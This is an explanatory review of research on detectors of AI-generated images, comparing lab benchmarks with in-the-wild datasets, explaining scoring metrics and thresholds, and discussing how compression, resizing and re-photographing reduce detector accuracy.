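# Do detectors of AI-generated content generalise better when trained on in-the-wild data than on lab benchmarks?

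## Lab data, in-the-wild data and how detectors are scored

A detector of AI-generated content is a classifier, a program that takes a text or an image and returns a score for how likely it is that a generative model produced it, rather than a person or a camera. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples of both kinds. A detector generalises if it keeps working on generators, subjects and sources that its training examples did not include. Most detectors generalise poorly, often scoring above 95% on collections that researchers built in the lab but far lower on material that people have posted online.

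Since 2023, several research groups have tried the obvious remedy of training on the posted material, both images and text. Their findings depend a good deal on what they counted as "in the wild" and which score they reported.

### What a detector picks up in training

To build an image detector, the developer usually takes a neural network that has already learned some general visual task and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The network then processes batches of photographs and AI images, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the number for AI images and lower it for photographs. In end-to-end training the algorithm may change every weight, while with a frozen encoder it changes only a small classifier on top of the pretrained network. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (Yang, Goenawan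 and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step as a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which turns the raw number f into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5, the detector labels the image AI-generated.

This procedure lets the network learn any difference between the two sets of training examples that lowers its error, whether or not that difference comes from AI generation itself.

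Researchers hope that the difference a detector learns is a trace of the generator. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators, enlarge a small internal representation step by step, which leaves a regular grid in the image's frequency spectrum. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by repeated denoising, leave fainter marks that tend to be specific to one model. This is one reason to expect detectors to struggle with unfamiliar generators.

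A detector can also rely on accidental features of the dataset, and GenImage, a widely used lab benchmark, has several. A lab benchmark is a dataset whose AI examples the researchers made themselves, from a known and usually short list of generators. *GenImage* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines all 1,331,167 photographs in its version of ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes such as candles and lighthouses, with 1,350,000 AI images. Seven diffusion models (Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong, GLIDE, ADM and VQDM) and one GAN, BigGAN, generated the AI images. The prompt was "photo of" plus the name of the class, except for ADM and BigGAN, which take the class label directly. The dataset has eight subsets, one for each generator, and each includes its own share of the photographs. The usual experiment trains a detector on one subset and tests it on all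 eight.

Detectors are very accurate on images from the generator they were trained on. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified at least 98.5% of images correctly in every such test. When trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it also scored 98.2% on Wukong, but it scored only 54.9% on Midjourney and 52.0% on BigGAN, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GenImage's photographs and AI images also differ in incidental ways. The photographs are JPEG files, which lose some detail to compression, and come in many sizes, while the AI images are lossless PNG files in four fixed sizes. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors exploit this by compressing the AI images. Accuracy fell sharply even with mild compression, because the detectors now classified AI images as photographs. Compression could have caused this by removing genuine generator traces, so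 the paper also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. A detector trained on the Midjourney subset recognised 80.5% of them as photographs in their original form, 94.8% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression, so JPEG compression alone made it more likely to classify an image as real.

Size mattered too. BigGAN's images measure 128 by 128 pixels, and the detector trained on them recognised most photographs except the very small ones.

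Grommelt and colleagues then retrained with photographs and AI images of matching compression and similar size, using the three generators that output 512 by 512 pixels. The training set shrank from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, and by a similar amount for a second network. The before and after figures do not come from identical files, because they also compressed the PNG test images before scoring the retrained detectors. Accuracy fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong. Zhu and colleagues had attributed the transfer between these two generators to their similar architecture, but the generators also share an image size, which accounted for part of the apparent generalisation.

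The choice of photographs can cause a similar problem. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, ran published detectors on DALL·E 3 images, some matched to photographs from one collection and some to photographs from another. The same detector could score images matched to one collection as real and images matched to the other as fake, which the researchers attributed to biases in the detectors' training data. Text datasets can have the same flaw. If the AI essays in a training set answer one list of questions and the human essays another, a detector can tell them apart by topic.

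### Three things that "in the wild" can mean

In-the-wild data, strictly defined, is material collected where people posted it, with unknown generators, compression, resizing and edits. For one such dataset, ITW-SM, Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, gathered 10,000 images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X, half of them AI-generated. They kept each file as the platform served it but excluded memes, screenshots and images with heavy text overlays, so even this dataset leaves out some of what people post.

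Labels for collected posts are never quite certain, a problem that lab benchmarks avoid. ITW-SM labels images mainly by who posted them (verified accounts for photographs, accounts known for sharing AI work for the rest), followed by a manual review. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) instead uses language and vision models to pick AI images out of fact-checking articles. When people checked 300 of the results by hand, the labels had a precision of about 92%. Some errors were real photographs that someone had reused out of context. The subjects of collected posts can also be unrepresentative. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, point out that AI-art communities favour images that show off what a generator can do, and such images may not look much like everyday photographs.

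Researchers also use "in the wild" for large numbers of community-made generators. For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) downloaded thousands of models that hobbyists had uploaded to a model-sharing site. These generators are wild in the sense that Park and Owens did not choose them one by one, but the images are not wild, because Park and Owens produced them and saved nearly all of them without compression.

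The remaining meaning of "in the wild" is simulated sharing, where lab images are put through the kinds of damage that posting causes. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition dataset of 108,750 real images and 185,750 AI images, which the organisers made with 42 generators instead of collecting them from social media. They then distorted half of the validation and test images with one to five operations in a row. The competition used 36 types of operation, including blur, noise and compression by neural networks.

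A result for one of these kinds of data may not hold for another, because they vary different things. Images from community generators vary the generator but leave the files clean, while simulated sharing varies the processing over a known list of generators. Real posts vary everything at once, including the subject. In *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from the same group as the competition, processing the images changed which detector did better. The team fine-tuned two detectors, DMID and UFD, on the same images. DMID was better at separating AI images from photographs on clean test images, but UFD was well ahead after the team processed those test images.

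### The scores

Recall is the share of AI examples that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made examples that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, or at least never reduces either. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on AI examples and the accuracy on human-made ones:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

A detector that gives every image the same label gets a balanced accuracy of 50%. Balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy when the test set has equal numbers of AI-generated and human-made examples.

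The false-positive rate often gets too little attention. If one image in a hundred on a feed is AI-generated, a detector with perfect recall and a 10% false-positive rate will flag about ten photographs for every AI image.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does without a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random AI example above a random human-made one. Guessing gives 50%. Average precision (AP) also runs through all thresholds. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are AI-generated, and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

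AP = ∫₀¹ precision(r) dr

Unlike AUC, AP depends on the proportion of AI-generated examples in the test set, so random guessing scores about 50% only if that proportion is half. Papers often average AP over several test sets or generators and call the result mAP.

### A detector that ranks well and decides badly

Suppose a detector scores ten photographs and ten AI images as follows.

| | Scores |
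|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.20 |
| AI images | 0.15, 0.24, 0.27, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44 |

The AI image scores higher than the photograph in 99 of the 100 possible pairs. The exception is the AI image at 0.15 paired with the photograph at 0.20. The AUC is therefore 99%, and average precision is just over 99%. But all twenty scores are below 0.5, so at the usual threshold the detector classifies every image as a photograph.

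| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 90% | 0% | 95% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 10% | 95% |

Some detectors have a high AUC but classify images poorly at a fixed threshold. One that Guillaro and colleagues trained for comparison had an AUC of 98.8% on DALL·E 3 images but a balanced accuracy of only 56.6%. In the REALIS experiments, DMID had an AUC of about 92% on one generator's images but detected only 35% of them at a threshold of 0.5.

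Yang and colleagues explain why the errors so often fall on the same side. During training the detector comes to rely on flaws common in the AI images it has processed. A new generator's images lack those flaws, so their scores slide towards "real". In their notation f(x) is the log of the odds that image x is AI-generated, given the training data. For a new generator the correct log odds are f(x) + Δ(x), where

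Δ(x) = log [P_test(x | AI) / P_train(x | AI)] + a term for any change in the share of AI images.

Images typical of the new generator were rare among the training examples, so the first term is positive and the right threshold for f is below zero. If Δ is roughly the same for all the AI images, shifting the threshold by a constant corrects the error. Yang and colleagues estimate that shift from a small sample of the new data, with or without labels.

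Guillaro and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee having such a sample in a realistic setting. The constant shift is also an assumption, and a feed that mixes images from a dozen generators may well need a different shift for each.

The threshold also affects what a published accuracy figure means. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports accuracy at the threshold its detector learned, and also an "oracle" accuracy at whichever threshold worked best on the test set. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) reports accuracy at a threshold fitted to the evaluation images, which is much closer to the oracle figure. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) uses a stricter method, choosing the threshold on validation data and locking it before testing. Even a locked threshold reflects a choice about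 which errors are worse, since a newsroom worried about publishing a fake will accept more false alarms than a website that penalises users whose images are flagged.

GenImage reports only accuracy, which leaves some doubt about its well-known failures. The 54.9% on Midjourney could mean that the detector could not tell generated images from real ones, or that it ranked them tolerably well but its threshold was in the wrong place.

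### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether in-the-wild data trains better detectors than lab data, an experimenter has to change only the training data and keep everything else the same, including how the detector crops its input. When Konstantinidou and colleagues changed only the cropping method, DMID's average AUC over three test sets rose from 78.8% to 89.5%, a gain as large as many papers claim for new data.

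A fair comparison between lab and in-the-wild data requires training sets of equal size, because in-the-wild collections are often larger and more data can itself improve accuracy. In GenImage, increasing the number of AI training images from 1,600 to 162,000, all from the same generator, raised accuracy across the eight generators from 60.9% to 72.1%. Park and Owens held the total number of images fixed in their experiment on the number of generators.

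People tend to overlook the human-made examples in training sets. Konstantinidou and colleagues compared a lab training set of 400,000 images with one of 1.2 million built on TWIGMA, a collection of AI images from Twitter. The lab set's photographs came from two low-resolution collections, while those used with TWIGMA came from a third source with larger images. If the detector trained on the TWIGMA set does better, the cause could be the AI images from Twitter, the tripled size of the training set or the different photographs.

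The test set should come from neither training source, because a detector has an advantage on data from the source it was trained on. On GenImage, for example, detectors score almost perfectly when they are trained and tested on images from the same generator. Randomly splitting one collection does not remove this advantage, and it can also put near-copies in both the training and test sets. REALIS, whose AI images were made from descriptions of real ones, keeps each real image in the same split as the AI images derived from it. Overlap can also be less obvious. Konstantinidou and colleagues tested their TWIGMA-trained detectors on ITW-SM, which takes some of its images from X, formerly Twitter, where TWIGMA's images were also collected.

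## How far lab-trained detectors fall on images from social media and art sites

Lab-trained detectors leave a lot of room for improvement on images posted online, so in-the-wild training data could help there. Li, Yan and colleagues measured the shortfall in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (NeurIPS 2025), using a benchmark called AIGIBench. They retrained 11 published detectors on the same lab images, keeping each detector's original settings, and ran them all on 25 test sets.

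Of these sets, 23 each contain the output of one known image generator or face-swapping tool and an equal number of photographs. The other two come from the web. For SocialRF, the team searched X, Facebook and Reddit, using hashtags such as #aiart and #fakephoto to find AI images and tags such as #realphoto to find photographs. CommunityAI takes its AI images from ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, where artists and hobbyists share pictures. Each of these two sets has 4,500 AI images and 4,500 photographs.

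The team trained every detector twice. One training set had 72,000 images of cars, cats, chairs and horses from ProGAN, a GAN from 2017. The other added images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, for 144,000 in total.

### Most posted AI images pass as photographs

The table shows the detectors' results after training on the larger set. "Caught" is recall, and "accepted" is the share of photographs the detector correctly did not flag as AI-generated. All figures are percentages.

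| Detector | ProGAN: AI images caught | SocialRF: photographs accepted | SocialRF: AI images caught | CommunityAI: photographs accepted | CommunityAI: AI images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 13.4 | 100.0 | 5.1 |
| CNNSpot | 95.3 | 94.7 | 7.5 | 97.3 | 5.3 |
| Gram-Net | 97.2 | 92.6 | 11.5 | 99.0 | 6.2 |
| LGrad | 94.1 | 83.7 | 22.2 | 98.9 | 11.4 |
| UnivFD | 98.9 | 53.3 | 55.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 |
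| FreqNet | 99.4 | 68.5 | 39.3 | 98.9 | 12.2 |
| NPR | 98.9 | 96.3 | 21.9 | 99.9 | 8.2 |
| DFFreq | 96.3 | 96.2 | 17.5 | 99.9 | 7.3 |
| LaDeDa | 99.7 | 97.8 | 19.4 | 100.0 | 9.0 |
| AIDE | 95.3 | 97.2 | 18.4 | 99.0 | 9.3 |
| SAFE | 99.9 | 99.6 | 16.4 | 100.0 | 8.5 |

All eleven detectors caught at least 94% of the images from ProGAN, a generator whose images they had trained on. On SocialRF, nine of them missed more than three quarters of the AI images, and on CommunityAI, ten missed nearly 90% or more. On both datasets, the detectors rarely mistook photographs for AI images, because they classified almost every image as a photograph.

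UnivFD, which AIGIBench lists as CLIPDetection, runs each image through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It trains only a small classifier on the output and leaves CLIP unchanged. On SocialRF it caught more than half of the AI images but also flagged 47% of the photographs, so its balanced accuracy was 54.4%. It did better on CommunityAI, where it scored 67%, the best result of the eleven detectors.

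Labelling errors cannot explain much of the gap. Hashtags give less reliable labels than the verified accounts and manual review behind ITW-SM, and some people surely tag photographs #aiart, but mislabelling could account for SAFE's 16% only if most of the images under those tags were photographs.

Most of these detectors ranked the SocialRF images poorly, so a better threshold would have helped little. Average precision on SocialRF, where guessing gives 50%, ranged from 50.6% to 68.4%.

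Adding a second generator to the training set did not help much either. The best accuracy any detector reached on SocialRF was 58.2% after training on ProGAN alone and 59.1% after training on both. The second generator did make ResNet-50 more likely to label images as real. Across all 25 test sets, the share of photographs it accepted rose from 65.6% to 95.7%, while the share of AI images it caught fell from 52.7% to 27.9%. Seven other detectors shifted the same way, but UnivFD and FreqNet shifted in the opposite direction.

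### Images that people had already taken for real

Li, Yan and colleagues threw out images that looked obviously fake. In *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) filtered an earlier test set, Chameleon, much more harshly. They used search terms written by the language model GPT-4 to collect more than 150,000 AI images from the same three art sites, plus more than 20,000 photographs, mostly from sites such as Unsplash. They then dropped small images, duplicates, unsafe material and pictures that fitted their descriptions poorly.

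Twenty annotators then judged whether a camera could have taken each AI image, without knowing where the images came from. Two people rated each image, and the team kept only those that both called real. That left 11,170 AI images, about 7% of those originally collected, and 14,863 photographs.

The team trained nine existing detectors and their own, AIDE, on three lab sets: ProGAN, the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of GenImage, and all of GenImage. AIDE combines CLIP features of the whole image with noise features from its most and least detailed patches. After training on all of GenImage, eight of the ten detectors caught fewer than 10% of Chameleon's AI images. PatchCraft, which compares textured and smooth patches, caught 1.4%, although it had averaged 82.3% accuracy on GenImage after training on one generator.

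The overall accuracies, between 55.7% and 65.8%, look better than this, but they are misleading. Photographs make up 57.1% of Chameleon, so a program that labels every image real scores 57.1%. A detector called Fusing got that score while catching only 0.02% of the AI images. The uneven mix also distorts the ranking. AIDE has the best accuracy, 65.8%, but UnivFD has a higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of photographs accepted. AIDE caught 26.8% of AI images and accepted 95.1% of photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 60.9%, while UnivFD caught 85.5% and accepted 41.6%, for 63.5%.

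Training on all eight GenImage generators instead of one did not reliably improve recall. It raised AIDE's recall from 20.3% to 26.8% but lowered the recall of GramNet, a texture-based detector, from 17.7% to 8.2%.

Later detectors have improved on Chameleon by very different margins. *MiraGe* (2025) reports over 90% on GenImage but 69.06% on Chameleon. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) reports an accuracy 19.93 points above the previous best, with errors spread more evenly between photographs and AI images. However, gains on Chameleon do not always carry over to images that have passed through several apps or a printer.

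### Unfamiliar generators

Images posted online differ from lab images in several ways at once, and each makes detectors miss AI images for a different reason. The most familiar difference is that the images may come from a generator the detector wasn't trained on. Such images lack the marks the detector learned to flag, so it classifies them as real.

This also happens on AIGIBench's clean test sets, which involve no social media, but unevenly. SAFE caught 99.8% of images from FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model it had never trained on, but 1.8% of those from DALL·E 3. Face swaps were harder still, with ten of the eleven detectors catching under 7% of the images from the BlendFace tool. A face swap keeps most of the original picture, so there is less generated material to find.

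A detector will probably become less accurate as new generators appear. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, using 23 released variants of 16 detection methods on 12 datasets. They ran the detectors as most users would, without retraining and with the threshold at 0.5. Average accuracy across the detectors fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. It was 87% on images from ProGAN and 73% on those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 24% for Midjourney v7, 21% for Flux Dev and 18% for Firefly v4. However, a few detectors remained nearly perfect on some recent models.

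Many of these detectors were trained on images from ProGAN or Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the older generators are often familiar to them. Ren and colleagues suggest this overlap is the likely reason that the older benchmarks are easy, which would mean release year is not itself the cause. The image files matter as well. The 11 AIGIBench detectors caught about 75% of FLUX.1-dev images on average, which is hard to reconcile with 21% for Flux Dev unless the two studies made or stored the images differently, or set up the detectors differently.

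There are other reasons to take only the broad trend from this study. Ren and several co-authors are affiliated with scam.ai, a detection company with an interest in how free alternatives perform. They give the mean accuracy of the top-ranked detector, Community Forensics, as 75.0% in one place and 78.0% in another. They also credit its lead partly to its being an ensemble of five models, but it is a single detector that Park and Owens trained on images from thousands of generators. They list Chameleon as the output of one generator. In their full results, nine detectors each have the same accuracy to three decimals on Chameleon and on an unrelated set of diffusion images, which looks like a copying error.

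### Compression, resizing and re-photographing

Even a familiar generator's marks can disappear before a detector gets the file. Many detectors rely on relations between neighbouring pixels, because generators build a picture by enlarging a smaller one. Suppose a generator doubles a row of three values, 10, 14 and 9, into six pixels:

10, 10, 14, 14, 9, 9

The differences between neighbours are 0, +4, 0, −5, 0, and the regular zeros show that the row was enlarged. If a website then shrinks the row to four pixels by averaging, the rounded values are 10, 13, 12, 9, and the differences become +3, −1 and −3, with no zeros. Real generators leave a subtler pattern than this, but resizing disturbs it in the same way. JPEG compression also damages the pattern, because it splits the picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the finest detail in each.

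Li, Yan and colleagues compressed their test images to JPEG quality 50, a fairly heavy setting. The average share of AI images detected across the 25 test sets fell from 63.0% to zero for SAFE, from 54.9% to zero for LaDeDa, from 67.0% to 1.5% for AIDE, and from 71.5% to 33.0% for UnivFD. Every detector classified at least 91% of the compressed photographs as real. SAFE's average precision dropped from 82.6% to 48.7%, so it could no longer rank AI images above photographs, and changing the threshold would not have helped.

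Even light JPEG compression can sharply reduce a detector's accuracy. In tests by Yan and colleagues on 16 generators, compressing images at JPEG quality 95, a change most people could not see, cut the accuracy of the LNP detector from 83.8% to 53.6% and that of AIDE from 92.8% to 75.5%.

Part of this may be the shortcut that Grommelt and colleagues found in GenImage, where detectors learned to treat JPEG compression as evidence that an image was real. Losing the traces of AI generation would also push scores towards "real", and the AIGIBench test cannot separate the two causes. FreqNet wrongly flagged a third of photographs on average, but after compression it accepted 99.5% of photographs as real and caught 1.4% of AI images. Its results on CommunityAI were similar, with 98.9% of photographs accepted and 12.2% of AI images caught. LGrad and ResNet-50 also performed similarly on compressed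 images and CommunityAI, so compression probably accounts for a good share of the failure on art-site images.

The way a detector prepares an image can do similar harm. Most networks need an input of fixed size, so a developer can either resize the whole picture or crop a piece at full resolution. SAFE's mean accuracy on AIGIBench was 79.9% with cropping and 64.9% with resizing. AIGIBench's main comparison crops images for SAFE but resizes them for at least five of its rivals, which exaggerates SAFE's lead. LaDeDa rises from 73.4% to 77.5% when its images are cropped too. Training on rotated, recoloured or partly masked images, in any combination tested, never raised a detector's mean accuracy by as much as two percentage points.

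RRDataset, introduced in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses real image damage instead of simulating it. The team gathered 10,000 photographs and 10,000 AI images. Most show newsworthy subjects such as wars, disasters, politics and public health, and the rest show everyday life. They put every image through two to six rounds of sharing on eight platforms, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and X. They also made a re-digitised copy of each image by scanning a colour print or by photographing a print, screen or projection. Each copy kept the original's label, so a phone picture of an AI image on a laptop still counts as AI.

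Seventeen detectors were trained on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and then fine-tuned on part of RRDataset, except for one whose training code was not public. AIGIBench and Chameleon did not give detectors this advantage, so the figures for original files are generous and the drops are more informative. The table gives the percentage of AI images caught by a selection of the detectors, the median of all 17, one general-purpose model and the human participants.

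| | Original file | After sharing | After re-digitising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 detectors | 79.0 | 44.6 | 32.6 |
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| GramNet | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| UnivFD | 64.8 | 44.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 79.4 | 69.2 |
| People, everyday scenes | 64.9 | 46.9 | 42.0 |
| People, news-type scenes | 46.2 | 23.3 | 29.2 |

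Sharing the images lowered recall for 14 of the 17 detectors, and re-digitising them lowered it for 16. SAFE had the highest recall on the original files and the highest accuracy on AIGIBench, but it was almost useless after the images had been sent through messaging apps a few times. Recall barely changed for AIDE and GramNet, but each wrongly flagged at least a fifth of the original photographs as AI-generated.

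DIRE and a related detector, DNF, use a diffusion model's denoising process to examine an image. Ordinary sharing barely affected their performance, but re-digitising cut the share of AI images DNF caught from 90.6% to 0.05%. A plausible reason is that re-photographing an AI image makes it a photograph, and these methods measure traces of the last device that captured it. *SPECTRA-Net*, which did so well on Chameleon, also got worse, catching 76.7% of AI images in the original files and 45.4% after re-digitising.

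Li, Wang and colleagues also asked ten vision-language models, which are general AI systems that accept pictures and text, to label the images with no special training. GPT-4o had an overall accuracy of 84.1%, and only one of the 17 detectors, DRCT-ConvB, did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 82.5%. Seven of the ten models missed more than half of the AI images even in the original files. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87.5% when the prompt included a warning about damage from sharing and re-digitising and an instruction to concentrate on content. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The strongest of them were still most accurate on original files, less accurate on shared ones and least accurate on re-digitised ones.

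### People choose what gets posted

People who post AI pictures have often generated dozens and kept the best. They tend to discard images with extra fingers, garbled signs or impossible shadows, so a detector that learned to detect such mistakes in raw generator output finds fewer of them online. Chameleon's annotators applied a stricter version of this selection, and AIGIBench's team also used an automatic rating of visual appeal to remove low-scoring images.

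The human part of the RRDataset study shows how many AI-generated images can get past such a filter. The 192 participants had no time limit and worked on 4K displays. Half of the images they judged were AI-generated, split equally between original, shared and re-digitised copies. The group that judged everyday scenes caught 64.9% of the original AI images. The group that judged news-type scenes caught 46.2% of the originals and 23.3% of the shared copies. Yet 89% of this second group said they lean towards "AI-generated" when they cannot decide, which does not match their answers.

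In a second round, after seeing two example images, the everyday group's recall on shared images rose from 46.9% to 66.3%, and the other group's from 23.3% to 42.2%. Li, Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that people learn quickly from examples. They describe no group that repeated the test without examples, so some of the gain could come from practice.

Choosing images that fooled people cannot fully explain the detectors' failure, because people can select only on what they notice. PatchCraft measures texture statistics that no annotator could have judged, and it still caught almost none of Chameleon's AI images. Its failure probably has more to do with how the art-site images were made. Many of their creators used commercial services or LoRA modules, small add-ons that retrain part of a generator for a particular style, and *MiraGe* adds that artists and photographers refined the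 results by hand. These tools and edits can change the pixel patterns that a detector learned in the lab. Yan and colleagues report no scores for the AI images that their annotators recognised as fake. Scores on those images would have shown how much of Chameleon's difficulty comes from the selection and how much from the way the images were made.

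## Replacing lab images with shared images: WildFake and TWIGMA

If the tools and edits behind art-site images change the pixel patterns that a detector learned in the lab, one remedy is to train the detector on such images. Two groups have tested this by training the same detectors on different datasets. One built WildFake, a dataset drawn partly from art communities, and the other used TWIGMA, the collection of AI images from Twitter. In both experiments, the detectors trained on shared images did better on unfamiliar data, often by more than ten points of AUC. It is harder to tell how much of that gain comes from the sharing, because much else changed too.

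### What went into WildFake

*WildFake* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) includes images that people posted on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share fine-tuned image generators, and images that users made with Midjourney, a commercial generator. Hong, Feng and colleagues expected these to represent the quality of ordinary AI images better than images that researchers generate themselves.

The rest of the dataset is closer to a lab benchmark than its name suggests. For GANs and other non-diffusion families, the team took sample images from the developers' code repositories or prompted the released models with captions from standard test sets. All the photographs come from existing research collections, such as ImageNet, COCO, CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) and LAION-5B (pictures and captions from across the web), which the team chose because developers train generators on them.

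The version of WildFake that Hong and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 has 2,557,278 AI images and 1,013,446 photographs. None of their experiments separates the community images from the rest, which would have been the most direct test of whether training on in-the-wild images helps detectors generalise.

### The same detectors, four training sets

The team trained six detectors on each of four datasets. Two of them, GenImage and ArtiFact, are lab benchmarks. ArtiFact has about 2.5 million images. Most of its AI images come from 13 GANs, and the rest come from 7 diffusion models. The third dataset, DiffusionDB, has 14 million images that users generated on Stable Diffusion's public chat server. It includes no photographs, so the team used WildFake's. The fourth was WildFake. The team tested every detector on held-out images from all four datasets and on a smaller lab set,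 DiffusionForensics.

Hong and colleagues report accuracy first, but it is close to useless here because most of the test sets have far more AI images than photographs. A program that labels every image "AI" would score about 61.3% on ArtiFact and 71.6% on WildFake, the share of AI images in each. ResNet-50 got the same scores on ArtiFact after training on either GenImage or DiffusionDB, and on WildFake after training on GenImage. The table therefore gives AUC in per cent, first for ResNet-50 and then for ViT, a transformer that others had already trained on web images.

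| Trained on | DiffusionForensics | GenImage | DiffusionDB | ArtiFact | WildFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDB | 49.4 / 47.8 | 48.5 / 42.8 | own data | 50.0 / 50.2 | 72.8 / 71.4 |
| GenImage | 77.9 / 85.3 | own data | 94.3 / 98.6 | 52.8 / 49.8 | 79.0 / 83.3 |
| ArtiFact | 76.7 / 82.5 | 82.9 / 85.0 | 68.1 / 73.2 | own data | unclear |
| WildFake | 83.4 / 97.2 | 89.3 / 89.7 | 99.2 / 99.9 | 75.3 / 68.8 | own data |

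The detectors all scored 99.3% or higher on their own data. The "unclear" cell replaces published scores that are identical to the DiffusionForensics scores in the same row, which is surely a copying error.

The detectors trained on WildFake had the highest AUC on every dataset that was not their own. They had an advantage on DiffusionDB, though, because its photographs come from WildFake and so resemble their training data. The fairest comparison between WildFake and GenImage uses DiffusionForensics and ArtiFact, two test sets that are part of neither. Training on WildFake instead of GenImage raised the mean AUC on these two from 65.4% to 79.4% for ResNet-50, from 67.6% to 83.0% for ViT, and from 70.4% to 87.7% for LASTED, a detector that learns from text labels as well as images.

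Most of that gain comes from ArtiFact, where the GenImage-trained ResNet-50 and ViT performed at about chance. The likely reason is that ArtiFact consists mostly of GAN images, and WildFake covers many GANs, from BigGAN and StyleGAN to the more recent GigaGAN, while GenImage covers only one. Hong and colleagues got the GAN images from the developers or generated them, rather than collecting them from sharing sites, so a broader lab benchmark might have brought the same improvement.

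DiffusionDB further complicates the case for shared images. All its AI images come from users, so on the AI side it is the most in-the-wild of the four training sets, yet it produced by far the worst results. ResNet-50 and ViT trained on it did no better than guessing on all three lab sets. Hong and colleagues blame narrow content, saying that DiffusionDB's images follow ImageNet's 1,000 category labels. But those labels were used by Zhu and colleagues to make GenImage, and elsewhere Hong and colleagues correctly describe DiffusionDB as images from a chat server. A better guess is that DiffusionDB did poorly because it contains a single family of generators. The imbalance may matter too, since training on 14 million AI images and about a million photographs would bias any network towards the "AI" label, unless the team used a balanced subset.

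Training on one type of generator did not guarantee that a detector would work on its successors either. A ViT trained only on images from WildFake's older GANs had an AUC of 51.1% on newer ones. By contrast, a ViT trained only on WildFake's Stable Diffusion images was at least 99.3% accurate on each of seven other diffusion generators. These included Midjourney, on which a ResNet-50 trained with GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images was only 54.9% accurate. Hong and colleagues credit the number and variety of the Stable Diffusion images, and the fact that some came from community sites. Such even scores could also result from a shortcut, such as some regularity in the photographs, but that should have helped with the newer GANs too, and it did not.

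Dataset size is the easiest confound to check, because the team also trained ResNet-50 on random fractions of WildFake. The image counts are approximate, and the last three columns give AUC in per cent.

| Training set | Images | DiffusionForensics | ArtiFact | Mean of all five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of WildFake | 180,000 | 72.6 | 63.0 | 78.1 |
| 1/8 | 360,000 | 75.3 | 66.0 | 81.3 |
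| 1/4 | 710,000 | 78.7 | 70.3 | 84.6 |
| 1/2 | 1.4 million | 81.2 | 72.8 | 87.5 |
| All of WildFake | 2.9 million | 83.4 | 75.3 | 89.4 |
| All of GenImage | 2.7 million | 77.9 | 52.8 | 80.7 |

ResNet-50 trained on a quarter of WildFake matched its GenImage result on DiffusionForensics and beat it by 17 points on ArtiFact, so size does not explain WildFake's advantage. Each doubling of the training data still added two to three points to the mean AUC, with the last adding the least.

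Detectors trained on WildFake also withstood compression much better than the lab-trained ones in AIGIBench, several of which stopped flagging anything. JPEG compression at quality 35 lowered ResNet-50's AUC on WildFake's own test images from 99.9% to 87.7%, and ViT's from 99.9% to 95.0%. The networks may have gained some tolerance from training on files that people had compressed before posting. But shrinking the images to 64 pixels lowered ResNet-50's AUC to 39.8%.

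### AI art from Twitter

TWIGMA is in-the-wild data in the strict sense. Chen and Zou (2023) searched Twitter for 19 hashtags, including #aiart, #midjourney and #dalle2, from January 2021 to March 2023. They found about 2.2 million tweets and kept 805,650 images after removing duplicates. They built the collection to study what people do with image generators, not to train detectors, and it has no human-made class.

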